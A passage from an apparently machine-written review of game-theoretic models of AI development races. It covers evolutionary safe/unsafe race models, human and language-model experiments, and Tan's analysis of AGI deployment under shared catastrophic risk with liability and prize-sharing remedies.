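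Stafford and colleagues caution against focusing mainly on changing the size of the gap between leader and laggard, and suggest that building trust may work better. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the laggard give up one kind of technology and the leader share other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when technological leadership is very valuable, whether it holds also depends on the size of the gap.

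## Races played over many rounds: evolutionary models and experiments

Most of the models so far assume that actors work out the best reply to their rivals. Companies may instead notice which approaches succeed and copy them. Evolutionary game theory models this kind of imitation. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use it in *To regulate or not* to find out when careful development spreads among competing AI developers and when it dies out.

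In their model, two teams race to dominate a field through AI. In each round a team plays either SAFE, following safety precautions, or UNSAFE, ignoring them. Precautions cost money and take time. A safe team completes one step per round, while an unsafe team completes s steps, where s is its speed and is greater than 1. A race of W steps therefore takes a safe team W rounds and an unsafe team W/s rounds.

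The teams also earn money from the existing market in each round, and faster teams take a larger share. In the main example, s is 1.5. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If only one team is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that finish together split it.

Unsafe teams risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned but leaves their rival's earnings intact. For a team that is unsafe in every round, the probability of a setback is p.

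### How a strategy spreads by imitation

Han and colleagues imagine a population of 100 players who race each other in pairs. Some always play safe and some always play unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, which means that they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. From time to time, one player compares its average payoff with another player's and adopts the other's strategy with probability

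1/(1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

The number β measures how much success affects whom players copy. When β is 0, players copy each other at random, and when it is large, they almost always copy whoever is doing better. If β is 0.1 and the other player earns 10 more, the probability of copying is 73 per cent. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

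If players rarely try strategies at random, one strategy usually takes over the whole population before anyone tries another. How common each strategy is in the long run then depends on which takeovers are easiest. Players using a new strategy at first meet mostly players using the old one, and if the new strategy spreads, they later meet mostly each other. Over a complete takeover, they meet both kinds about equally often. Imitation in a large population therefore favours the risk-dominant strategy, the one that does better against an equal mix of the two, even if no player thinks about what its rivals will do.

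### The three zones of a short race

When the race is short and the prize is large, market earnings hardly matter. With 100 steps and a prize of 10,000, for example, two safe teams each earn an average of 50 per round from the prize and only 1 from the market.

Two safe teams split the prize, and each half counts as 1, so R = 1. A safe team that races an unsafe one loses and gets almost nothing, so S = 0. Two unsafe teams also split the prize, but they earn it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p, so P = s(1 − p). An unsafe team that races a safe one wins the whole prize, so T is twice P, or 2s(1 − p).

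Two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones if P exceeds R:

s(1 − p) > 1, that is, when p < 1 − 1/s.

Imitation favours safety if R + S exceeds T + P:

1 > 3s(1 − p), that is, when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

These boundaries create three zones. Han and colleagues call the low-risk zone the innovation zone, because unsafe play spreads and gives the teams higher payoffs. In the high-risk compliance zone, safe play spreads and gives higher payoffs. Between them is the dilemma zone, where the teams would get higher payoffs by playing safe, but unsafe play spreads through imitation. When s is 1.5, the dilemma zone covers risks from 0.33 to 0.78. The table gives the payoffs at four levels of risk.

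| Risk of a setback (p) | Both safe (R) | Unsafe alone (T) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Game | Imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe play |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe play |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 | Stag hunt | Unsafe play |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | Stag hunt | Safe play |

Mutual safety becomes an equilibrium inside the dilemma zone, when R is at least T. This requires p to be at least 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 in the example. Between 0.67 and 0.78, no team in a safe population gains by switching alone, but random experiments are more likely to tip a population from safe to unsafe play than the reverse. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium at every p below 1, because a team that switches to safety alone loses the prize.

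The innovation zone exists because Han and colleagues average payoffs over rounds, which makes finishing early valuable in itself. This assumption fits a firm that can move straight on to another race. If teams cared only about the total prize, s would drop out of the formulas and the innovation zone would disappear. Mutual safety would then be an equilibrium when the risk is at least 0.5, and imitation would favour it when the risk is above 0.67.

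Conditional players, who start safe and then copy their rival, don't change the boundaries of a short race. Against a rival that is always unsafe, such a team falls behind in the first round, and copying the rival afterwards only keeps the gap from growing. The rival's lead lasts until the end and decides who gets the prize. In the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, retaliation can sustain restraint because a country that accelerates first has better odds for only one round.

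More competitors make the dilemma worse. With N teams the lower boundary stays the same, but the upper one rises to

1 − 1/(NHs), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With five teams and s = 1.5, the dilemma zone extends to 0.94. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then beats all the safe ones.

Giving the whole prize to the winner also has a strong effect. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most models focus on winner-takes-all races, and adds that joint safety testing, shared benchmarks or profit-sharing could make real development more cooperative. In the two-team example, if the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, mutual safety would become an equilibrium at a risk of 0.56 instead of 0.67.

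### When enforcing safety makes the teams worse off

A rule that forces everyone to be safe helps the teams in the dilemma zone. At p = 0.5, it raises each team's payoff from 0.75 to 1. In the compliance zone it makes little difference, because safety spreads anyway. In the innovation zone it harms the teams. At p = 0.1, two unsafe teams earn 1.35 each, and the rule lowers that to 1. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should find out which zone a race is in before they act. This may be impossible early on, when it would be most useful, because the effects of a new technology are hard to predict until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to control.

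Welfare in this argument means the racers' average payoff. If each setback harms the public as much as it harms the team, unsafe play is better overall only when p is below 0.17, half the original limit. If the harm to the public is ten times the harm to the team, the limit is 0.03. The public may also gain from getting a technology sooner, which would raise the limit. So the argument against regulating low-risk races applies mainly to products whose failures hurt their makers, and is much weaker for systems that could harm many other people.

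Teams could also police each other. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add safe players who slow down unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge, but lose some speed themselves. If the punishment stops both teams, safe punishers have the advantage whenever p exceeds 1 − 1/s, a condition that holds throughout the dilemma zone and nowhere in the innovation zone. But punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses risk-taking in much of the innovation zone. Rewards, which speed up a safe partner, avoid this problem.

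*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* proposes a way to regulate without knowing p. Two teams can agree before a race to be safe, and only a team that breaks the agreement is punished, so a team that openly refuses to sign may take any risk. The most successful committed players are safe with other signatories and unsafe with everyone else, which prevents a rival from exploiting them by refusing to sign.

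When the risk is low, teams that refuse to sign and play unsafe take over the population. Committed punishers take over in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and teams that always play safe without any agreement take over at higher risks. Teams therefore end up behaving roughly as they should in each zone. The scheme works less well when punishment harms the punisher as much as the violator, because some teams then sign and break their word. It also relies on teams finding out about violations, and it protects only the signatories, since teams that refuse to sign are agreeing with each other to impose risk on anyone else their race can affect.

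### Long races and shared setbacks

If the race takes a million steps and the prize is still 10,000, the prize adds only 0.005 per round to what each of two safe teams earns. Market earnings then determine which strategy does better. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2(1 − p) each, so both teams do better if they are unsafe when p is below 0.5.

But imitation favours conditional safety over constant unsafe play once p exceeds 0.25. Conditional players earn 1 with each other and almost 2 with an unsafe rival, which adds up to about 3. Unsafe players earn 2(1 − p) with either kind, which adds up to 4(1 − p) and is less than 3 when p is above 0.25. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, players therefore end up more careful than is best for them. Han and colleagues suggest that policy should encourage risk-taking in this situation, the opposite of their advice for short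 races.

That advice depends on a questionable assumption in the model, that a conditional player who copies an unsafe rival bears no risk of a setback because it is slightly behind. Such a player is itself unsafe in almost every round. If it faced the same risk p as its rival, it would earn 2(1 − p) instead of 2. Imitation would then favour safety only when p is above 0.5, which is also when safety is better for the teams, so there would be no excess caution to correct.

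Monitoring also matters more in long races. In Han and colleagues' model, a regulator catches unsafe teams with some probability, and a caught team earns nothing that round. Losing a round's income is trivial compared with the prize in a short race, but in a long race it makes unsafe play much less attractive and lowers both thresholds, to 0.17 and 0.33 if the regulator catches half of all unsafe rounds.

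Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that hit the rival. In a short race these change nothing, because a safe team that is behind has almost nothing to lose. In a long race they make unsafe play more common, since safety no longer protects a team's income from a reckless rival. If the rival loses everything too, conditional safety spreads only when p is above 0.5, as in the corrected calculation. These shared setbacks are mild compared with the shared damage in earlier models, because they can take away what a team has earned in the race but can never leave it worse off than if it had not raced.

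### Networks of unequal actors

In the models so far, each player is equally likely to race against anyone in the population. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places players on networks, where each player races against its neighbours, adds up the payoffs from those races and copies only neighbours. On a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the three zones hardly change.

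The results change a lot on a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have very many links and most players have few. Unsafe play becomes rarer in short races, and the dilemma zone shrinks but doesn't disappear. The effect is strongest when a player's neighbours also tend to be linked to each other. It almost vanishes when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each player's payoff by its number of races, so it depends on hubs earning more by taking part in many races at once. A likely explanation is that neighbours copy a successful hub, so an unsafe hub is soon surrounded by unsafe rivals and earns less, while a safe hub benefits from the safety of its imitators.

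Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some players permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race with p = 0.5, a few of these committed hubs move much of the network towards safety. With p = 0.1, when players gain from taking risks, most of the others keep taking them, so little of that gain is lost. In a long race, one committed hub among 1,000 players is usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the players would earn more by being unsafe.

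Given these results, it could make sense for a regulator to concentrate on the most central firms in the wider industry, where some companies compete in many markets and most in only one or two. A fully connected population better describes the race to build the most capable AI models, because it involves a handful of developers who nearly all compete with each other. Hubs in this model have more connections than other players but no more talent or computing power, so we can learn little from the results about differences in capability.

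### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of the race on people. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 completed the experiment. South Africans made up 44 per cent of the people in their analysis. Each participant ran a company that competed with one anonymous rival, and both could see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

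The game was the one used earlier to illustrate safe regions, with the payoffs per round given above and a prize of 100 points, worth £2. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Both players stop at the same time in this version, so unsafe play gains a lead but doesn't bring the prize forward. If players are either always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety and mutual unsafe play are both equilibria at maximum risks between about 51.5 and 92.1 per cent. The lower boundary is close to the 50 per cent that the simpler model gives when only the total prize counts. The 60 and 90 per cent groups both fall in this range, but safety is risk-dominant only in the 90 per cent group, so behaviour should differ sharply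 between them.

The option of copying a rival strengthens that prediction. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who are always unsafe tie, and each expects 6.8 points. If one of them instead starts safe and then copies the other, it loses by half a step but runs no risk and keeps about 16.6 points. By the same calculation, once players can copy, mutual unsafe play stops being an equilibrium at a maximum risk of about 76 per cent.

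*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates of unsafe play that an evolutionary model of this game predicts when success strongly influences imitation. The table compares these predictions with what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Predicted unsafe play | Unsafe play by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

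Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between 60 and 90 per cent, where a collapse had been predicted. They had registered this comparison before collecting data, and added the 10 per cent group afterwards. That group's higher rate is statistically significant if every participant counts as an independent observation, but not in regressions that account for participants playing in pairs.

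Their evolutionary model can reproduce the roughly flat pattern, but only if imitation depends very weakly on success and players often choose at random. The model fits because that much noise makes payoffs matter little, so the fit is poor evidence that the thresholds guide behaviour. Players missed out on a lot of money. At 90 per cent, two players who were always safe would have earned an average of £1.18 each, compared with 14p each for two who were always unsafe.

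Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. These choices measured their willingness to take risks, but did not predict how safely they played, which was also contrary to a preregistered hypothesis.

### Falling behind and copying the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for either hypothesis, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round, before allowing for how moves and race position interact. Players who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later.

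The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, each step of lead cut the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players had been safe. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, the estimates show leaders slightly more likely than laggards to be unsafe again.

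In another regression, of a type the researchers planned in advance, the effects of lagging and of the rival's last move both narrowly miss statistical significance. None of these patterns establishes a cause, because the researchers did not assign players to be ahead or behind. A player is usually ahead because it has been unsafe more often, so its position in the race partly reflects what kind of player it is.

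The results fit the theory that laggards gamble, but don't confirm it. The tendency to copy a rival has better support, and it matches many earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people often answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. In a race, this habit can spread unsafe play after one careless move, but it can also keep play safe if both players start carefully.

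### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues, including both researchers who ran the human experiment, published results from seven language models playing the same game. They tested two OpenAI models, three of Google's Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Five of the seven are small, cheap models, although the paper's title calls the group "frontier". Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, which gave 60 records of play per model to compare with 340 from people.

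Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe least often (17 per cent of the time), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (22 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56 per cent, and the Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The next table shows how five of the models responded to risk over whole races, with ten races for each model at each risk level.

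| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models played more recklessly than people, but their play changed much more with the risk. GPT-5-nano played cautiously even at a 10 per cent risk, where two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the theory, playing unsafe almost constantly at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

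Players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues checked all the records against 11 common patterns of moves and found all 11 among people. GPT-5-nano's play fell almost entirely into three patterns and Claude Opus 5's into two. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, but about half of its records fitted none of the 11. Some narrowness is expected, because 340 different people should vary more than one model playing the same game 60 times. It would be fairer to compare people with a mixture of models, or one model with one person playing repeatedly.

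The models also differed in what best predicted their next move. The best predictor was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two Gemini models. These comparisons are rough because the statistical model for people did little better than chance. Also, when an AI model plays its own copy, both often make the same move, so it is hard to tell whether a player is copying its rival or just being consistent.

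Instructions also had a large effect. Pham and colleagues told five of the seven models how much appetite for risk their company's executive had, on a six-level scale. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play in those five by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model's rate of unsafe play therefore depends partly on its instructions and is not a fixed trait that would carry over to other tasks.

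Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races between three, four and five copies of the same model, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84 and 87 per cent of the time. This doesn't refute the prediction that larger races are more dangerous, because the payoffs per round and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players.

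It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues checked comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters also changed how it played. The larger models may do better, but until someone tests them, a low rate of unsafe play might reflect a good grasp of the risks or just a preference for the word "safe".

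### What a £2 race can show about firms and states

The human experiment is a fair test of whether people facing these payoffs behave as the equilibrium thresholds predict. The participants did not, even though the rules were explicit and everyone had passed a comprehension test. Firms and governments know their payoffs much less precisely, so there is little reason to expect a real race to become safe just because the danger has crossed a calculated threshold.

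It is unclear whether real actors would take more or less risk than the participants. Participants could lose at most a few pounds of winnings, and nobody could end up poorer than they began. A company that risks bankruptcy, or a government that risks lives, may be more careful. But the real prize is also far larger, and someone who expects to lose everything by coming second may take risks that nobody would take for £2. Boards, engineers and regulators can object to an organisation's decision, while each participant had two minutes to decide alone. Participants also could not talk, sign agreements or expect to meet the same rival again, all of which help real actors to cooperate.

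The design cannot show that competition causes unsafe play, because every participant had a rival and the rewards for speed were the same in every group. Unsafe play also earned more in each round whatever the rival did, so some people might have chosen it as often without a rival. A comparison group whose members each played alone for the same money would have helped separate the desire to beat a rival from the desire to earn more each round.

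The biggest difference between these experiments and the races that worry people most is that each player's risk affected only that player. A setback did not harm the rival, and a player who fell behind was safe however careless it had been. The experiments therefore give no evidence about how people or language models behave when one actor's mistake can ruin everyone, including those who held back. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limit and suggest that future experiments could also test transparency, advance commitments, liability and a coordinated slowdown.

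## Deploying first when a catastrophe would hit everyone

In the races that people and language models played, an unsafe player risked only its own winnings. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, studies a race between two states to deploy AGI in which a failure by either would ruin both. (Tan revised the paper in May 2026, and it has also circulated as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.) Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter either state. This is right if each state is sure that the other is about to deploy, but not if each can reasonably hope that the other will wait.

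Tan asks why the United States and China are spending heavily to get AGI sooner when its value is extremely uncertain. In finance, an investment that nobody can undo resembles an option, because an investor who waits can still invest later, after learning more. Great uncertainty should therefore make investors patient. Tan explains the rush as preemption. Waiting has little value for a state if its rival would use the time to get AGI first, and might cause the catastrophe anyway.

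### Three thresholds for deployment

The first state to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Deploying costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe and creates a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. (S stood for the sucker's payoff in the earlier games.) With probability 1 − π the system fails, and each state loses D. The expected payoffs are:

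- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan expects S to be close to zero, because AGI might give the leader lasting economic and military dominance. The probability π rises with time spent on safety research, but with diminishing returns. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent takes as long as raising it from zero to 90.

A state would rather lead than follow when V is above the preemption threshold,

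I / [(1 − 2S)π].

D is missing from this formula because the follower loses as much in a catastrophe as the leader does. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. But a leader expects to gain from deploying only when V is above the survival threshold,

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

The social planner counts both states' losses and would deploy only when V is above

[I + 2(1 − π)D] / π.

With I = 1, π = 0.9, D = 100 and S = 0, the three thresholds are 1.1, 12.2 and 23.3. Tan calls the range between the first two the "suicide region". At V = 5, for example, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower expects to lose 10, so each state would rather lead, even at a loss. When V is between 12.2 and 23.3, the leader expects a gain, but the follower's expected loss is larger. A state that fully accounts for its own losses may therefore still deploy too early. If ten countries rather than two would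 each lose 100 in a catastrophe, deployment would benefit them jointly only when V exceeded 112.

Doubling D to 200 leaves the preemption threshold at 1.1 but raises the survival threshold to 23.3, so the suicide region widens. The survival threshold minus the preemption threshold increases by (1 − π)/[(1 − S)π] for each unit of D. Tan reverses the sign in Proposition 3, stating that the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold increases with D.

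Tan's printed condition for the region to exist is also wrong. It contains V, although neither threshold depends on V. Comparing the thresholds directly shows that, for any S below one half, the region exists when

D > S × I / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)].

If S is zero, any damage creates a suicide region. In the example, if the follower gets 40 per cent of the prize, D must exceed 20 to create one.

### What each state gets if nobody deploys

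The cancellation effect comes from comparing leading with following, and a state can follow only if its rival deploys. Tan's payoffs leave out the case where both states wait, as did the British army memorandum that Jervis criticised.

This gap affects Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence. For a nuclear first strike, Tan sets the payoff from holding back at about zero, because a state that can retaliate stays safe by waiting. The threshold for striking is then [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which is the survival threshold with S set to zero, and it rises with D. Damage deters a nuclear strike but not AGI deployment because Tan compares striking with peace, but compares deploying with a rival deploying first.

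Tan treats the cases differently because a state that has lost the race to AGI cannot retaliate. But a lone deployer at V = 5 expects to lose 6.5 even without retaliation, so the danger of the technology is itself a deterrent.

We can add the missing case by assuming that mutual waiting is worth zero to each state and that chance decides who leads if both deploy at once. The table applies these assumptions to the example. The analysis uses Tan's payoffs, but Tan does not state this result.

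| Prize (V) | Deploys alone | Both wait | Both deploy | Waits while rival deploys | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.1 | 0 | −10.05 | −10 | Harmony |
| 5 | −6.5 | 0 | −8.25 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 15 | 2.5 | 0 | −3.75 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25 | 11.5 | 0 | 0.75 | −10 | Deadlock |

Tan's three thresholds are the boundaries between these four games. The suicide region is a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium whenever V is below the survival threshold, so the suicide region lies entirely inside the safe region. Raising D widens both regions.

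Which equilibrium the states reach depends on trust. Let w be the probability that the rival will also wait if this state does, and suppose that a state that deploys now is sure to be first. With S at zero, deploying is better than waiting when

V > [I + w(1 − π)D] / π.

This is Tan's preemption threshold when w is zero and the survival threshold when w is one. At V = 5, a state should wait if it thinks there is at least a 35 per cent chance that its rival will also wait. Doubling D lowers the required chance to 17.5 per cent, and multiplying D by ten lowers it to 3.5 per cent. A large enough catastrophe therefore deters every state except one that is almost certain its rival will deploy.

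The same analysis reconciles Tan with Abraham and colleagues, whose shared cost also cancels only if the rival accelerates.

More generally, possible damage gives an actor a reason to hold back only to the extent that holding back makes the damage less likely. If a rival will deploy an equally risky system anyway, holding back prevents nothing. When holding back would reduce the danger, the reason to do it grows with the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, a leader that pauses keeps the frontier from moving further ahead of safety until its rival catches up, and a high enough hazard rules out the equilibrium in which both firms race.

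Tan replies that the race is already under way. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the argument without the mathematics. It says states will race despite a high risk of catastrophe because they consider guaranteed defeat worse. But defeat is guaranteed only if the rival deploys.

As evidence of a race, Tan cites enormous computing projects in both countries, American export controls on chips, and OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband a team working on the safety of superintelligence. These are reasons to think w is low, but they don't show that the race is in the suicide region. Tan places it there without estimating V, π or D. Governments would spend just as heavily if they thought the prize was above the survival threshold, or if they didn't believe in the catastrophe.

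Tan expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they don't change the payoffs, but in a stag hunt an agreement only has to create trust.

### Why mutual waiting may not last

If the technology becomes safe, a pause has to end at some point, and the states may then race to be first. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) provides a way to analyse this problem, and Tan's model builds on it. In Weeds's model, two firms compete for a patent whose value fluctuates, and each can pay once to start a research project that may succeed at any time.

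Like Tan, Weeds compares starting first with starting second. Weeds also compares starting first with a plan in which both firms delay until the best date for a joint start. If starting first is ever better than the joint plan, one firm starts early. If it never is, both firms can wait, and they wait longer than a firm without a rival would, because neither wants to set off a patent race. Weeds compares the waiting firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one sprints for the finish. Waiting is more likely when the patent's value is volatile and when research takes a long time to succeed.

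In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Fudenberg and Tirole found that two firms can both adopt a technology late if the gain from adopting first is small. Tan assumes that this gain is very large in a race to AGI.

Suppose V stays at 5 while safety research steadily raises π. If both states wait until AGI is almost certainly safe and then draw lots to decide who deploys, each expects about 2. But once π passes 98 per cent, a state that deploys alone expects more than 2, so each is tempted to deploy slightly early. A state that foresees this wants to deploy earlier still, and so does its rival. This continues until leading is no better than following, when π equals I/V, or 20 per cent. Deploying then carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each state expects to lose 80.

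This reasoning supports Tan's pessimism, although Tan does not use it, but it also shows how strange the prediction is. In ordinary patent races, preemption stops when the leader would only break even, because a firm that loses the race keeps its money. In Tan's race, the leader's mistake may ruin the follower, so an actor can prefer to lead even at a huge expected loss. But a state would deploy at an 80 per cent risk only if it were certain that its rival was about to do the same and had followed the same long chain of reasoning, and real governments are unlikely to be certain of either.

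Two changes would break the chain. One is to give the follower at least 40 per cent of the prize, which at V = 5 removes the incentive to deploy early. The other, less welcome, is a limit on how safe the technology can become. If safety research could never raise π above about 96 per cent, deploying alone would never be profitable and both states could wait indefinitely. In this model, mutual restraint is easiest to sustain if nobody expects the technology to become safe enough to use.

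### Believing that a rival is less safe

The calculations so far give both states the same chance of deploying safely. Tan also considers a state that thinks its own chance, π_self, is higher than its rival's, π_rival. With S at zero, the advantage of leading over following becomes

π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the damage a state expects to prevent by deploying before a less careful rival. Damage no longer cancels out, but it now encourages deployment instead of deterring it.

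A small difference in beliefs can have a large effect. If a state in the example puts its own chance at 90 per cent and its rival's at 85 per cent, the premium is 5, and the advantage of leading over following rises from 3.5 to 8.5. The preemption threshold falls below zero, so the state would rather deploy a worthless system than let its rival go first. A difference of one percentage point is enough to bring the threshold to zero.

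Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Each has justified his company's progress partly by suggesting that others would be less safe, which can't be true for all three. Askell and colleagues note that OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. Such a promise could remove the saviour premium, but only if the company that made it accepts that its rival is safe.

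The premium also makes waiting harder when both states might hold back. At V = 5, a state that considers itself safer should wait only if it thinks there is at least a 57 per cent chance that its rival will too, up from 35 per cent when the two are equally safe. Considering itself safer doesn't affect whether the state does better by deploying alone than by mutual waiting, since the rival doesn't deploy in either case.

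Tan links the saviour premium to the unilateralist's curse, an idea from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), but the two are different problems. The curse arises when any of several people can take an action for the common good, and each estimates its value with random error. The most optimistic estimate then determines whether anyone acts. In one example, a single person would take a harmful action about 16 per cent of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about half. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas the saviour premium exists only because the value depends on who deploys. The premium also doesn't require a mistake, since one developer may really be safer.

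Still, their remedies may help when developers' beliefs differ. Developers could share their evidence about safety, although some of it may be dangerous to share. A developer could also ask how far to trust its own estimate if everyone else who has looked at the question is less optimistic. In another of their examples, four people who reason this way, without communicating, each act only if their own estimate of the benefit is well above zero.

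Unequal beliefs also complicate the effect of a warning shot, a limited disaster that shows how dangerous AI is. Tan predicts that a warning shot would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, and might speed it up by raising the saviour premium. That prediction holds for a state that is certain its rival will deploy. If a warning shot doubles the estimate of D in the example, the advantage of leading over following rises from 8.5 to 13.5. But waiting is now justified if the rival is at least 45 per cent likely to wait, down from 57 per cent. A state that thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to wait would therefore deploy before the warning shot and hold back after it.

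### Making the deployer pay

Tan's first remedy is to add private damage, in the form of a liability X that only the leader pays if its system fails. With S at zero, the preemption threshold becomes

[I + (1 − π)X] / π.

This equals the planner's threshold when X is 2D, or 200 in the example. An ordinary liability rule would charge the leader only D, for the harm to the follower, because the leader already suffers its own loss. That is too little here because the leader's own loss cancels out when it compares leading with following, so the liability has to cover both losses. If ten countries were exposed, the liability would have to be 10D.

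A liability of 2D moves the suicide region without narrowing it, although Tan describes the liability as eliminating the region. A leader whose system fails now loses 3D, so the survival threshold rises from 12.2 to 34.4 while the preemption threshold rises from 1.1 to 23.3. At the new preemption threshold, the leader still expects to lose 10, the same as the follower. The liability does prevent deployment until the two states would gain jointly, if we treat the payment as a transfer and not as a further loss.

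The main difficulty is the size of the liability, which in the example is more than eight times the prize that would justify deployment. Tan accepts that no company or government could post twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends liability mainly for severe disasters that society would survive. A smaller liability still helps. At X = 50, the preemption threshold is 6.7 instead of 1.1.

Because no court could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, Tan proposes that the leader put up the money before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The leader would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In Tan's formula, however, the leader pays only if its system fails. If deploying without a certificate always meant forfeiture, the required amount would be 2(1 − π)D, which is 20 in the example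 instead of 200. The scheme needs a certifier who can tell safe systems from unsafe ones and an authority that can make the leader pay. Such an authority is easier to imagine for companies than for the sovereign states in Tan's model.

Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear much of the cost of failures, but they doubt that this would be enough for AI. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters, and courts may be too slow if AI advances quickly.

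In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) identifies the same cap on losses among frontier AI developers, along with a race for market share and a tendency for founders to be overconfident. Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. The insurer could inspect developers, charge riskier ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents, so the scheme works only if the inspections and prices outweigh that effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund the research.

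Private insurance cannot cover the end of the world, so Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that are correlated with uninsurable ones. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards might be unconstitutional in the United States, that suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find, and that the awards would give developers only a vague signal about which risks to reduce. It argues instead for a government insurance programme that charges developers according to their risk. In Tan's model, this fee would work like the certain forfeiture, because the developer pays it whether or not a disaster happens. Someone would still have to estimate π and D to set the fee.

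Even a large charge might not deter a state that expects AGI to bring total dominance. Tan acknowledges this and so combines liability with a second remedy that reduces the reward for being first.

### Sharing the prize

If the follower is guaranteed a larger share of the prize, being second is less of a disaster. Tan calculates that the preemption threshold reaches the planner's threshold when the follower's share is

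S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

In the example, S* is 0.476, and it approaches one half as D grows. The table shows the results for other shares, with the planner's threshold fixed at 23.3.

| Follower's share (S) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 15.3 |
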